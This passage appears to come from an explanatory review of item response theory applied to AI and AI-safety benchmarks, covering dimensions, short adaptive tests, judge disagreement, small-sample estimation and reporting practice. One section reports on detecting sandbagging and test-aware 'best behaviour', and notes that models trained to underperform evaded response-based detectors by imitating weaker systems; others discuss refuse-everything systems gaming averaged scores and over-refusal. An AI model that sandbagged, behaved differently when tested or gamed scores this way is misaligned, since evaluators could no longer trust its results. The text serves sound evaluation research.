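The third dimension is the least certain. One version of a standard test for the number of dimensions supported three, and another supported two. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted models with several abilities directly to the individual items, the stricter criterion also favoured two. They treat "at least two dimensions" as the firm conclusion.

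The names of the dimensions are also doubtful, since AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer both test refusal of harmful requests but neither falls in the refusal group. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two benchmarks scored by searching for set phrases. A system that refuses in unusual words could lose points on both, so some of what they share may be the scoring method rather than a kind of safety. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that the dimension names summarise statistical patterns and still need validation.

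#### How refusing everything can raise the average

Suppose an evaluator averages four pass rates, three from tests of harmful requests and one from a test of harmless requests. A developer then changes the system so that it refuses every request.

| | Harmful requests, test 1 | Harmful requests, test 2 | Harmful requests, test 3 | Harmless requests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70% | 70% | 70% | 80% | 72.5% |
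| After | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 75% |

The average rises by 2.5 points although the system has become useless. Adjusting each test for difficulty would not help, because a system that refuses everything would still get the highest possible ability estimate on each of the three tests of harmful requests. The weighting causes the rise. If the evaluator first averaged the three similar tests and then weighted the two behaviours equally, the score would fall from 75% to 50%.

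An average is also hard to estimate when models that score high on one test tend to score low on another. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, and tried to reproduce the resulting ranking with 25 adaptively chosen items. The rank correlation was 0.79. It rose to 0.96 when they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard score so that all three scores tended to rise together.

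However, the reversed score gives credit for refusing harmless requests. It measures strictness better, but nobody should want a system to maximise it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting separate abilities when benchmarks diverge, and justifying the weights in any combined score. The item response model can reveal the conflict, but the weights still depend on how bad each kind of error is.

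### Safety mixed with reasoning

A single benchmark can contain the same conflict. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) looks for it item by item. Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, is a nonprofit research organisation. Its method gives each system two abilities and each item a separate discrimination for each ability, so the chance of a pass is

P = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d),

where d sets how easy the item is overall. An item with a large a₁ and a small a₂ mostly measures the first ability.

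Ai2 fitted this kind of model to the results of 100 open-weight systems on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six of general reasoning and ten of safety. Although Ai2 did not label the benchmarks by type, the model's two main dimensions matched general reasoning and safety. The same two dimensions appeared each time Ai2 repeated the analysis.

WildJailbreak, one of the safety benchmarks, has 2,000 harmful prompts that try to get around a system's safeguards and 250 harmless ones that test for excessive refusal. If every prompt counts equally, a system that refuses everything scores 89%. Results on the harmful prompts mainly tracked safety, while results on the harmless ones mainly tracked general reasoning. A plausible reason is that a system has to understand a suspicious-looking request to see that it is harmless.

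Other safety benchmarks depended even more on reasoning. Scores on BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, correlated at 0.85 with general reasoning and almost not at all with safety. One BBQ question is about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, and a system may answer wrongly because it loses track of who did what. On WMDP, the test of dangerous knowledge, systems that reasoned better scored lower because a wrong answer counts as safe. A developer could improve a system's WMDP score by making the system less capable in general.

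Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could not have found this pattern because their eight benchmarks included no tests of general reasoning. Ai2 acknowledges that the dimensions found always depend on which tests are included. All of its systems also date from March 2025 or earlier.

Ai2's method predicted 79% of held-out results correctly, compared with 70% for a simpler method that used each system's overall score on the benchmark. But the plain average was slightly better at ranking systems on held-out items. Ai2 also warns that someone could use its estimates to find the most informative safety questions and remove them, leaving a test that an unsafe system could pass.

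### How short can the tests be?

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built a fixed test of 25 items for each of their three dimensions. They used three-quarters of the systems for calibration and the rest for testing, and averaged the results over 20 random splits. The table compares these tests with random sets of 25 items.

| Dimension | Error: chosen items | Error: random items | Rank correlation: chosen items | Rank correlation: random items |
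|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Choosing items improved the truthfulness ranking most and made almost no difference for contextual harm. A blog post by the same team, also called *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, describes the errors as about 5% of a standard deviation. Errors that small would give almost perfect rankings, which the tests did not achieve, so the errors are more likely to be fractions of the full score, about 4 to 7 percentage points.

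On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, ten adaptively chosen items estimated the full score with 18 to 34% less error than ten random ones. Rankings based on the adaptive items had correlations of 0.92 to 0.94 with the full rankings. The paper's headline saving of 97 to 99% is based on ten items being between 1% and 3% of these benchmarks.

The advantage of adaptive testing shrank to between 4 and 21% at 25 items. By 50 items, random selection estimated the score at least as well as adaptive testing on five of the eight benchmarks. Adaptive testing kept its lead for longer on a score that combined all eight, with OR-Bench-Hard reversed. Random selection needed about 55 items to match the accuracy of 25 adaptive ones, and the two methods were about equal beyond 100. Spagliardi and colleagues concluded that adaptive testing works on safety tests even though they cover very different kinds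 of harm.

With 25 random items, reversing OR-Bench-Hard raised the rank correlation for the combined score from 0.65 to 0.82, a larger gain than any method of choosing items gave.

### Checking whether the results reflect normal behaviour

A safety score is of little use if a system behaves differently when it recognises a test, or if the company serving the system has quietly replaced it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried three checks that need only the system's responses.

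#### Improbable patterns of passes and failures

A person-fit statistic measures how improbable a pattern of results is, given the system's estimated ability. The system in the first worked example had an estimated ability of 0.80 and passed two of three items, whose difficulties were −1, 0 and 1. That pattern had a probability of 33% if the system failed the hardest item and 4% if it failed the easiest. The 1PL gives the same ability in both cases, even though failing the easiest item is 7.4 times less probable. Over hundreds of items, the effect of such unexpected results accumulates. The usual statistic takes the logarithm of the pattern's probability, subtracts the value expected at that ability, and divides by the standard deviation. A large negative value means the pattern is much less probable than expected at that ability.

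In human exams, strange answer patterns can be a sign of cheating or carelessness. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues asked whether such patterns could also reveal sandbagging, which usually means deliberately underperforming on a test. They imitated it by telling systems in the prompt that an evaluation was under way and that they should be as cautious as possible. This made the systems look safer than usual, which is more like being on best behaviour than underperforming, but either way the test result misrepresents normal behaviour.

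The instruction applied to every item, to the system's weakest category of harm, or only to items containing a trigger phrase. The check used 196 HarmBench items, with its threshold set so that it would wrongly flag 10% of 171 systems without the instruction.

Person-fit flagged 28 of 31 runs (90%) in which the system was cautious only in its weakest category, and 29 of 30 (97%) in which it reacted to a trigger phrase. It flagged 11 of 31 runs (35%) in which the system was cautious throughout. A system that is more cautious on every item produces much the same pattern as one that is naturally cautious.

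The 10% false-positive rate would be a problem in routine use. If 10 of 1,000 systems behaved selectively during tests, the check would flag about 9 of them along with 99 honest systems, so only about one flag in twelve would be correct.

#### Changes in ability

The second check compares a system's ability on a new 40-item test with an earlier estimate. Being cautious throughout raised the estimated ability by a median of 1.69 logits, and the check flagged 84% of those runs. Selective caution raised it by only 0.24 to 0.35 logits. Together, the two checks detected 94 to 97% of each kind of run. However, a system counts as flagged if either check flags it, so the combined false-positive rate must be at least 10%.

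This check requires an earlier estimate from a time when the system behaved normally. If the system has behaved better than normal in every test since its release, the check has no change to detect.

#### Response fingerprints

Two systems with the same ability usually fail different items. The 134 systems form 8,911 pairs, and a 40-item test could separate all but 41 of those pairs by ability on at least one benchmark. The remaining 41 pairs still disagreed on a median of 1,052 items. An auditor who has kept a system's old responses can therefore use them to identify the system.

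Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this on 16 online services, which offered 14 distinct systems, by collecting new responses to 500 items. They correctly identified 13 of the 14. They could not distinguish two listings, apparently because both provided the same system under different names.

A fingerprint never matches exactly, because online services do not always give the same response twice. Results from repeated runs of the same service differed on a median of 2.8% of Do-Not-Answer items but 25% of TruthfulQA items, where small changes in wording can push a response across the similarity threshold. One service's results differed from its own results two months earlier on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items, compared with an expected 2.0%, so the system behind the name had probably changed. An auditor who did not know the expected rate for that service might have dismissed the difference as noise.

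#### Systems that try to avoid detection

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used prompts to induce all the sandbagging in this study. They did not test systems trained to hide their behaviour, which they say may be harder to catch. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) supports this concern. Its red team built systems to underperform, and these systems evaded detection methods that used only their responses by imitating weaker systems. A good imitation of a weaker system would also have a normal person-fit statistic.

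### Is safety an ability at all?

The 2PL assumes that a higher position on the scale always means a better chance of passing. This makes sense for mathematics, but more of a safety-related trait is not always better, because a system can be too cautious as well as too reckless.

In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) distinguish capabilities, which concern how a system's behaviour changes as a task becomes more demanding, from propensities, or tendencies, which concern how it changes with incentives. For example, whether a system gives forbidden advice may depend on how the user justifies the request, how urgent the need seems and whether anyone appears to be watching. A pass rate on a fixed set of prompts averages over these conditions without showing which of them matter.

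Voudouris and colleagues also object to the usual way of applying item response theory to AI. They call it circular because if an item is "difficult" only because many systems failed it, its difficulty cannot explain the failures. They add that two equally difficult items may be hard for unrelated reasons, and that the estimates shift when the set of systems changes. Konstantinos Voudouris is also a senior author of the study of eight safety benchmarks, so he sees some use in the method.

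The complaint about shifting estimates is weaker, because shared items can keep the scale fixed. The lack of an explanation is a more serious problem for safety, because evaluators need to predict behaviour in situations they cannot test, such as a real attack on a power grid.

Voudouris and colleagues propose four steps:

1. Define the system under test, including any filters and tools around the language model.
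2. State which features of a situation are expected to influence its behaviour.
3. Measure those features without using the system's results.
4. Vary them and record how the probability of the behaviour changes.

METR's time horizon already follows part of this approach, because it measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it. Propensities have no comparable measure. Voudouris and colleagues admit that nobody knows which cues most strongly elicit deception. They hope to extrapolate from harmless tasks to dangerous ones, as engineers estimate a material's strength without breaking it. This works only if a model's behavior has the same causes in both kinds of task.

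#### A curve that rises and then falls

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, replace the 2PL's rising curve with a hill. Each item has a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and a system is likely to pass if its tendency θ lies between them:

P = A · σ(a′(θ − l)) · σ(a′(u − θ)).

The first σ falls towards zero when the system has too little of the tendency, and the second does when it has too much. The constant A = 1 / σ(a′r)², where r is half the distance between the limits, makes the chance of passing exactly 100% at the midpoint. The slope a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1 is steeper for narrow intervals, which keeps the chance near 50% at each limit.

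The table compares this curve with a 2PL curve for an item about financial risk. The tendency is risk aversion, the limits are −3 and 1, and a is 1. The 2PL curve has a difficulty of −3.

| Risk aversion, θ | −5 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill-shaped curve | 4% | 54% | 100% | 54% | 4% |
| 2PL | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% | 99.8% |

An extremely risk-averse system is almost certain to pass under the 2PL, but it will probably fail under the hill-shaped curve because it turns down good bets. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the hill-shaped curve becomes the ordinary 2PL, so the new model covers both cases.

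The width of the interval depends on the situation. Suppose a system has to choose the pot with more money and is biased towards red. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight bias is enough to cause a mistake. If the blue pot holds $200, the system can have a much stronger bias and still choose correctly.

Refusal fits this scheme well. A system must be strict enough to refuse harmful requests but lenient enough to answer harmless ones. Scores on HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard could therefore place a system on a single scale of strictness without treating either extreme as the safest. But a system can also get better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, so a full account of refusal would need to include both strictness and this ability.

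#### What the experiments found

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measured four tendencies: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism (giving opinions on things one does not know about). They wrote about 250 easy questions for each, so that failures would reflect tendencies and not a lack of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 estimated each question's limits from a written rubric, so the limits did not depend on other systems' results.

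They then gave 12 language models prompts that asked for each tendency at seven levels, from −3 to +3. The correlation between the requested level and the estimated one was at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and tendency, but only four of the 12 models reached that figure for introversion. A low correlation could mean that a model did not follow the prompt or that the questions measured the tendency badly. Without any prompt, Llama 3.2 had an estimated risk aversion of −2.79, which is an extreme preference for taking risks.

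Knowing about tendencies helped slightly in predicting other results. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues trained a program to predict which items a system would pass, first from the abilities each item required and then from both the abilities and the tendencies it required. They measured accuracy with AUROC, the chance that the program rates a randomly chosen item the system passed as more likely to be passed than a randomly chosen item it failed. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. On questions that sometimes had no answer in the text provided, adding ultracrepidarianism raised the average AUROC from about 0.68 to 0.69.

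On six existing benchmarks, adding tendencies raised the AUROC by 0.019 when the program predicted results on an unseen benchmark. The gain appeared for 10 of 12 systems and was statistically significant. When the program had already seen items from the same benchmarks, the gain was only 0.0015 and could easily have been chance. This is evidence that the estimates carry some information, but it comes mostly from tests of reasoning and knowledge and does not show that the method can predict dangerous behaviour.

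#### A larger set of tendencies

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to 28 tendencies, including altruism, need for power and Machiavellianism. One language model wrote 8,376 items with intended limits, and another estimated the limits without seeing the intended ones. The estimates matched the intended limits exactly on 30.5% of items and came within one level at both ends on 83.2%.

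The second figure is weak evidence that the rater could distinguish levels of a tendency. Each item had one of six equally common intended intervals, three ruling out one extreme and three ruling out the other. A rater that recognised only which extreme was wrong, and always chose the middle interval of the three, would have been exactly right 33% of the time and within one level every time. Romero and colleagues have not yet used the items to estimate any system's tendencies.

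### Errors by automated judges

On most safety tests, a program or another language model grades each response as a pass or a fail. If this grader passes 10% of unsafe responses and fails 10% of safe ones, a perfectly safe system will have a recorded pass rate of about 90%, and a completely unsafe one about 10%. The 2PL assumes that the chance of passing can approach 0% or 100%, so these errors will distort its estimates for the items or the systems.

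Language models acting as judges agree much more on some kinds of harm than on others. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six language models judge the same responses. Some responses involved violence and other obvious harms, and others involved automated decisions or advice in regulated fields such as finance. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

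| English responses | Raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Is the response safe? Violence and similar harms | 92% | 0.60 |
| Is the response safe? Regulated advice and decisions | 74% | −0.04 |
| Did the system refuse? Violence and similar harms | 95% | 0.90 |

Raw agreement can mislead when most responses get the same label. Two judges that each label a random 95% of responses safe will agree about 90% of the time. On regulated advice, the six judges agreed no more than chance would predict. They were using different definitions of safety, and Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled most of these responses unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice at all.

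Giving every judge the same written definition may not solve this. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges and found that they mostly applied their built-in idea of safety even when the instructions gave a different one. The judges made better use of explanations of unfamiliar slang and recent events.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that automated judges are also unreliable on responses to deliberate attacks on a system's safeguards. Measured against human labels, their accuracy often fell close to chance, which made many attacks look more successful than they were.

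Item response theory has a standard way to allow for strict and lenient judges. The many-facet Rasch model adds a severity s for each judge to the 1PL:

P = σ(θ − b − s).

If a system has a 50% chance of passing an item under a judge with a severity of 0, it has a 27% chance under a judge who is one logit stricter. Estimating the severities requires several judges to score some of the same responses, which links the judges just as shared items link systems. *Rating the Raters* (2026) uses such a model for ratings of hateful comments. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) describes recent studies that use related models to check how severe and consistent automated judges are.

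A single severity per judge would not capture the disagreements that Vishnubhotla and colleagues found. Claude Haiku 4.5 was much stricter than the other judges on regulated advice but closer to them on violence, so it would need a separate severity for each kind of harm. The item response model also cannot detect a mistake that all the judges share. If every judge passes the same unsafe response, the item looks easy, and only human review will reveal the error.

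## Can the estimates be trusted when few systems have been tested?

With a few dozen systems and a long test, an item response model can usually rank the systems, but its estimates for individual items are rough. Reliable estimates of discrimination probably require hundreds of systems, and many systems on a typical leaderboard are so closely related that they add little new information.

### Why item estimates need many systems

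Human exams usually have many test-takers and few items. The psychometric simulations in *Diffusion limit of the 2PL model* (2026) use tests of 20 and 30 items, and Lalor and colleagues calibrated each of their items on answers from about 1,000 people. AI tests usually have far more questions than systems, as in the MMLU-Pro table, which has 48 systems and 12,257 questions.

A long test gives precise estimates of ability, because every item adds information about each system, but not of difficulty, because the evidence about an item comes from its own column of the table, which has only 48 cells. Suppose 30 systems of equal ability attempt an item and 27 pass. The item's estimated difficulty is ln(27/3), or 2.2 logits, below their ability. If two more had passed, it would be 3.4 logits below. With 1,000 systems, going from 900 passes to 902 would change the estimate by only 0.02 logits.

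The table gives approximate standard errors for an item of average difficulty with a discrimination of 1. It assumes that the analyst already knows the systems' abilities and that these abilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

| Number of systems | 15 | 30 | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error of difficulty | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Standard error of discrimination | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

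With 30 systems, a 95% interval for an item's discrimination runs from about 0.1 to 1.9, so the analyst can hardly tell a useless item from a very good one. The errors are even larger for very easy and very hard items.

Simulations by Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, show the same pattern. Errors in the item estimates fell with the square root of the number of systems, so halving them required four times as many systems. Takayama and Shimizu note that asking one system the same question repeatedly reduces the noise in its result but does not increase the number of systems tested. Kang's near-perfect rankings came from only 8 to 12 systems, but those were simulations with many trials in each cell.

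*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tried to fit a 2PL model to 15 systems, though it gives the usual minimum for a stable fit as about 200 test-takers. The fit did not converge, and its estimates ranged from −15.9 to 11.1 for ability and from −31.9 to 25.2 for difficulty. Even so, its ranking of the systems had a correlation of 0.986 with the study's main ranking, the same as if four pairs of adjacent systems had swapped places.

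Rankings can be accurate even when the item estimates are poor, because the errors partly cancel over many items. Under the 1PL, the ranking does not depend on the difficulties when every system has answered every item. The errors matter more when an evaluator uses the estimates to find faulty items, choose a short test or compare systems that took different items. Choosing the items with the highest estimated discrimination is especially risky with few systems, because some items will have high estimates by luck. The priors that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used on safety tests reduced this problem but did not remove it.

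### Simulations based on real benchmarks

Jiang and colleagues ran the most extensive test of these problems. They took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, simulated response matrices under three common item response models, and compared four estimation tools over 18,000 conditions. Two were classical methods, marginal maximum likelihood and Markov chain Monte Carlo. The others were variational inference and a pseudo-Siamese network, the type of neural network that Zhou and colleagues had used with results from 12 systems.

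The classical methods could become impractical on large benchmarks. The methods that could handle large tables sometimes gave unreliable item estimates and rankings when few systems had been tested or when abilities did not follow a bell curve. An evaluator with few systems and thousands of items may therefore be able to run only the methods that can give wrong results.

Many estimation methods assume that abilities follow a bell curve, but AI systems often form clusters. Suppose a table contains 40 weak systems and eight strong ones, with none in between. The strong systems will tend to pass every item whose difficulty is well inside the gap, and the weak ones will tend to fail it. The data then contain little information about which of those items is harder, and the estimates depend largely on the assumed distribution.

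Jiang and colleagues found that 30 test-takers gave poor estimates of item parameters, as Bulut (2026) reports in *Model or Scaffold?*. They recommend that analysts check their own case with a simulation. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) describes how such a recovery check works:

1. Fit the item response model to the real results.
2. Treat the estimates as true and calculate every system's chance of passing every item.
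3. Use those chances to generate a new table of passes and failures.
4. Fit the model to the new table in the same way, put both sets of estimates on one scale and compare them.

Bulut ran a similar check for coding agents, using simulated leaderboards with 27 or 54 agents and 200 or 500 tasks. The estimates had a correlation with the true values of 0.99 for abilities and 0.96 for difficulties. These results are compatible with the warning about 30 test-takers. The true difficulties had a standard deviation of 1.5 logits, so a correlation of 0.96 still allows a typical error of about 0.4 logits, close to the value for 30 systems in the table above. Bulut's simulation also left out discriminations, which are harder to estimate.

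A recovery check can show that too few systems have been tested, but it cannot show that the statistical model is wrong, because its simulated data come from that same model.

Some other checks are too easy to pass. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) calibrated items on 12 systems, then removed each system in turn, estimated the difficulties again, and reported that they were stable. But each new estimate reused 11 of the 12 systems, so close agreement was almost guaranteed. A different set of 12 systems could still give quite different difficulties.

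### Related systems count for less

A table of results can have far more rows than separate test-takers. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) calibrated MMLU on 1,000 open-weight systems from a public leaderboard. Of these, 869 were distinct, and they covered only 50 combinations of original family and size.

When Paquin and Jain split the 1,000 systems into random halves and calibrated the items on each half, the two sets of difficulties correlated at 0.992. This is good evidence that 500 systems are enough to remove most of the chance error. But each half probably contained systems closely related to some in the other, so the result does not show that the same items would be hard for an unrelated group of systems.

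Related systems provide less independent evidence when they fail the same items for reasons that ability does not explain, such as a gap in shared training data. Similar abilities alone do not cause this problem, because item response models allow any number of systems to have the same ability. The earlier formula for correlated items gives a rough estimate of the effect. If the results of 48 systems on an item have an average correlation of 0.1 after allowing for ability, they provide about as much information as 48 / (1 + 47 × 0.1) ≈ 8 independent systems. Adding more systems with the same correlation could never raise this number above 10.

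Coding agents also overlap because many use the same language models and scaffolds. Bulut analyzed 166 runs of SWE-bench Verified, 39 of which used the same scaffold. In the 35 runs where language models and scaffolds overlapped enough to separate their effects, the language model accounted for 81% of the variation in ability, the scaffold for 14% and the particular combination for 5%. The estimate for the language model is imprecise, with an interval from 54 to 93%, but two scaffolds around the same language model probably still provide much less evidence about an item than two unrelated agents would.

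### When an item is harder for some systems than others

All the formulas so far give each item one difficulty for everyone. An item has differential item functioning if it is harder for one group than for another group of the same ability.

#### Families of systems

Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, looked for such items in five benchmarks by comparing five families of open-weight systems, including Llama and Qwen, after allowing for differences in several abilities. They kept the half of the items that differed least between families, while preserving the mix of subjects and difficulty. They then scored systems from other publishers on these items.

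The overall rankings barely changed, but many close comparisons did. The table shows how often two systems from different families swapped places when their original pass rates were within one percentage point. HellaSwag asks systems to choose the most likely continuation of a passage.

| Benchmark | Swapped when using items that differed least between families | Swapped when using equally many random items |
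|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

No family gained consistently across the benchmarks, so the original tests were not simply biased towards one developer. A difference between families can also reflect a real strength that the analysis did not capture. But on four of the five benchmarks, a lead of less than one point over a system from another family depended heavily on which items were used.

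#### Languages

Translation can change difficulty even more. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) calibrated two translated tests separately in each language. The tests were MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and a version of Global MMLU in seven languages. About 100 systems took each test.

They measured agreement between the languages with Kendall's W, which is 1 if every language puts the items in the same order and close to 0 if the orders are unrelated. W was 0.54 for difficulty on MGSM under the 1PL, 0.41 for the guessing floor, and only 0.19 for discrimination under the 2PL.

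Systems may do worse overall in a language they know less well, but that alone would not change the relative difficulty of the items. To account for this overall difference, Dhar and colleagues used the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least as a common reference. Even so, 48% of the other MGSM items and 32% of the other Global MMLU items differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions. The average shifts were 1.1 and 1.5 logits, several times the standard error expected with 100 systems. Swahili had the highest share of affected items on Global MMLU, at 69%.

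Difficulties calibrated in English are therefore unsafe for scoring a test in Swahili. The simplest model, the 1PL, also performed best when Dhar and colleagues shortened the tests. On Global MMLU, they used four-fifths of the systems to choose half the items, then ranked the remaining systems on those items. Items chosen with the 1PL reproduced the full test's ranking almost perfectly. The correlation was 0.83 with the 2PL and 0.69 with the 3PL, about the same as for random items. All the systems had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so the results may differ for the largest systems.

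#### Individual systems

Sometimes the mismatch is between one system and a particular kind of item. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, studied this using 1,348 systems and 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard. Their latent space model places every system and every item on a two-dimensional map and adds the distance between them, d, to the 1PL:

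P = σ(θ − b − d).

A system is more likely to pass an item that is close to it on the map. One unit of distance has the same effect as one logit of extra difficulty.

Items with the same correct answer often formed groups on the map. In Web of Lies, a task with yes-or-no questions, one system passed all 122 items whose answer was "Yes" and failed all 128 whose answer was "No". Another did the opposite. One would expect these results if the first system always answered "Yes" and the second always answered "No". Their pass rates were 49% and 51%, so the 1PL would estimate almost the same ability for both, about average for the task.

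Such tendencies can also affect the ranking on the whole benchmark. A version of Phi-3-mini and a version of DeepSeek-R1 differed by only 14 correct answers in total, but on 2,158 items one was right and the other wrong. Luo and colleagues estimated how much each system gained or lost from its tendency to do better on items with particular correct answers. When they removed this effect from the scores, the Phi system fell from 396th to 814th and the DeepSeek system rose from 344th to 97th.

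The adjustment does not necessarily improve the ranking. In a separate test of 17 systems, Luo and colleagues compared rankings based on answer labels, such as A or B, with a ranking based on the text of the answers. Adjusting for the labels reduced the correlation between the label-based and text-based rankings from 0.98 to 0.88. The map is more useful for finding out why two systems differ than for correcting their scores.

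### Why difficulty changes over time

Evaluators usually calibrate items once and then hold the estimates fixed, as Hofmann and colleagues did in Fluid Benchmarking. This makes new systems easy to score, but it assumes that the same items are hard for them.

That assumption can fail when training methods change. Takayama and Shimizu estimated the discriminations of MMLU items mostly from systems on an archived leaderboard. Of the 270 high school mathematics items, 121 had a discrimination of zero, meaning they did not help distinguish those systems. Many current systems solve far harder competition problems, so the same items would probably separate them clearly from the older ones. A 2PL score computed with the old discriminations would not reflect that progress.

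Leaked items cause the opposite error. Suppose a test has 100 items of difficulty 1, and a new system has an ability of 1. It should pass about 50. If 20 items were in its training data and it passes all of them, it will pass about 60, and its estimated ability will rise to 1.4. Recalibrating on newer systems may hide the leak, because the items will look easy if most of those systems have seen them.

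Items that every system passes are also a problem, because the results put no lower limit on their difficulty and a prior has to supply one. The more items every system passes, the fewer remain to connect old systems with new ones. In Bulut's data, all 166 runs failed the same 27 of the 500 tasks. Once new systems begin to solve these tasks, the tasks will get their first useful difficulty estimates, and the strongest systems' scores may shift.

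Items that link old and new systems are less likely to leak if they stay unpublished. An evaluator can also calibrate these items separately on older and newer systems and replace any whose difficulty has changed relative to the others.

### Proposed remedies

#### More stable algorithms

Some fitting failures are purely computational. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) replaces the difficult likelihood calculation with a series of simpler least-squares problems. On six benchmarks with 2,211 systems and between 541 and 12,032 items, this method was 41 to 86 times as fast as the fastest alternative. The standard program mirt, which uses the EM algorithm, failed to converge on four of the six benchmarks. Another popular program, py-irt, which uses variational inference, was substantially less accurate in the paper's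 simulations.

These results agree with Jiang and colleagues' findings on classical and scalable methods. But a faster algorithm does not make up for missing evidence, and results from a table of 2,211 systems do not show how well the method works with 30.

#### Using answer probabilities

Most item response methods for AI accept only right-or-wrong results, as Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Toward a Unified Framework for Data-Efficient Evaluation of Large Language Models*. But on a multiple-choice question, a language model also assigns a probability to each option. A model that assigns 90% to the correct answer and a model that assigns it 40% may both be marked right, although the 90% is stronger evidence of ability.

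Takayama and Shimizu put these probabilities into the 2PL alongside ordinary results. In their simulations, adding 50 systems with probabilities to 100 systems with right-or-wrong results reduced item errors slightly more than adding another 100 with right-or-wrong results. But adding right-or-wrong results to a sample of probabilities could make the estimates worse at first, because the method weighted both equally even though right-or-wrong results are noisier. The gains also depend on how much the probabilities vary, which Takayama and Shimizu assumed rather than measured.

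Takayama and Shimizu also had real data on 22 systems, with probabilities from one leaderboard and right-or-wrong results from another. The right-or-wrong results tended to give higher ability estimates for the same systems. Much of the difference probably arose because right-or-wrong scoring gives full credit for a correct answer even if the system gave that answer a probability of only 40%.

Many commercial systems do not provide their probabilities, and systems that reason before answering may have no simple probability to report. The method is therefore less useful for many of the systems that evaluators most want to compare.

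#### Scoring difficulty without item response theory

*EIP* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) avoids curves and uses a method similar to the one Google developed to rank web pages. The method divides each item's difficulty score among the systems that passed it, and each system's competency score among the items it failed. Repeating these steps produces stable scores that give a system more credit for passing items that strong systems fail.

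Zhang, Hu and colleagues applied the method to 30 systems and 35,550 questions. Its difficulty estimates agreed with the consensus of human raters 90% of the time, compared with 50 to 53% for three item response models. Agreement with human raters is weaker evidence than it appears, because people and AI systems can find different questions hard, as the labels on GPQA-Diamond suggested.

The extra credit for hard questions can also reward luck. Qwen2-0.5B, a very small system that passed 20% of all questions, ranked above a DeepSeek system that passed 30%, because it passed 5.5% of the hard questions and the DeepSeek system passed 2.4%. Many of the questions were multiple-choice, so some of those passes may have been guesses. The 3PL would give them less weight. The method also bases its difficulty ratings on the same 30 systems, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that the estimates depended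 on which systems they included. Having few test-takers is therefore still a problem, even though the method avoids the problem of fitting curves.

### What to publish with a score

An evaluator who publishes a difficulty-adjusted score should also publish enough information for others to judge it:

- **The size and make-up of the table.** This includes the number of systems, families and items, the share of filled cells, and the number of items that every system passed or failed. For agents, it should also include the language models and scaffolds.
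- **The pass rate and the 1PL score.** If a more complex model changes the ranking, the evaluator should identify the items responsible.
- **Standard errors that include uncertainty about the items.** Many published errors treat the difficulties as known. Repeating the whole calibration on random samples of families would give a more realistic range.
- **A recovery check.** The simulation should use the real number of systems and the real pattern of missing results.
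- **Results with whole families left out.** This is a harder test than removing one system at a time, because the remaining systems are less likely to share the same quirks.
- **Predictions of results that the model has not seen.** These should include systems newer or stronger than those used in calibration, if the evaluator plans to score such systems.
- **Changes in the difficulty of shared items.** The evaluator should report these for each new release, and separately for each language.
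- **The result of every system on every item.** *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for making such data a requirement. Evaluators can replace the questions with code numbers to avoid leaking them. These data also expose simple mistakes. When Bulut compared the files for SWE-bench Verified with the published scores, one run with a reported pass rate of 69.6% had every task marked as a failure.

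## Could automated driving tests be scored this way?

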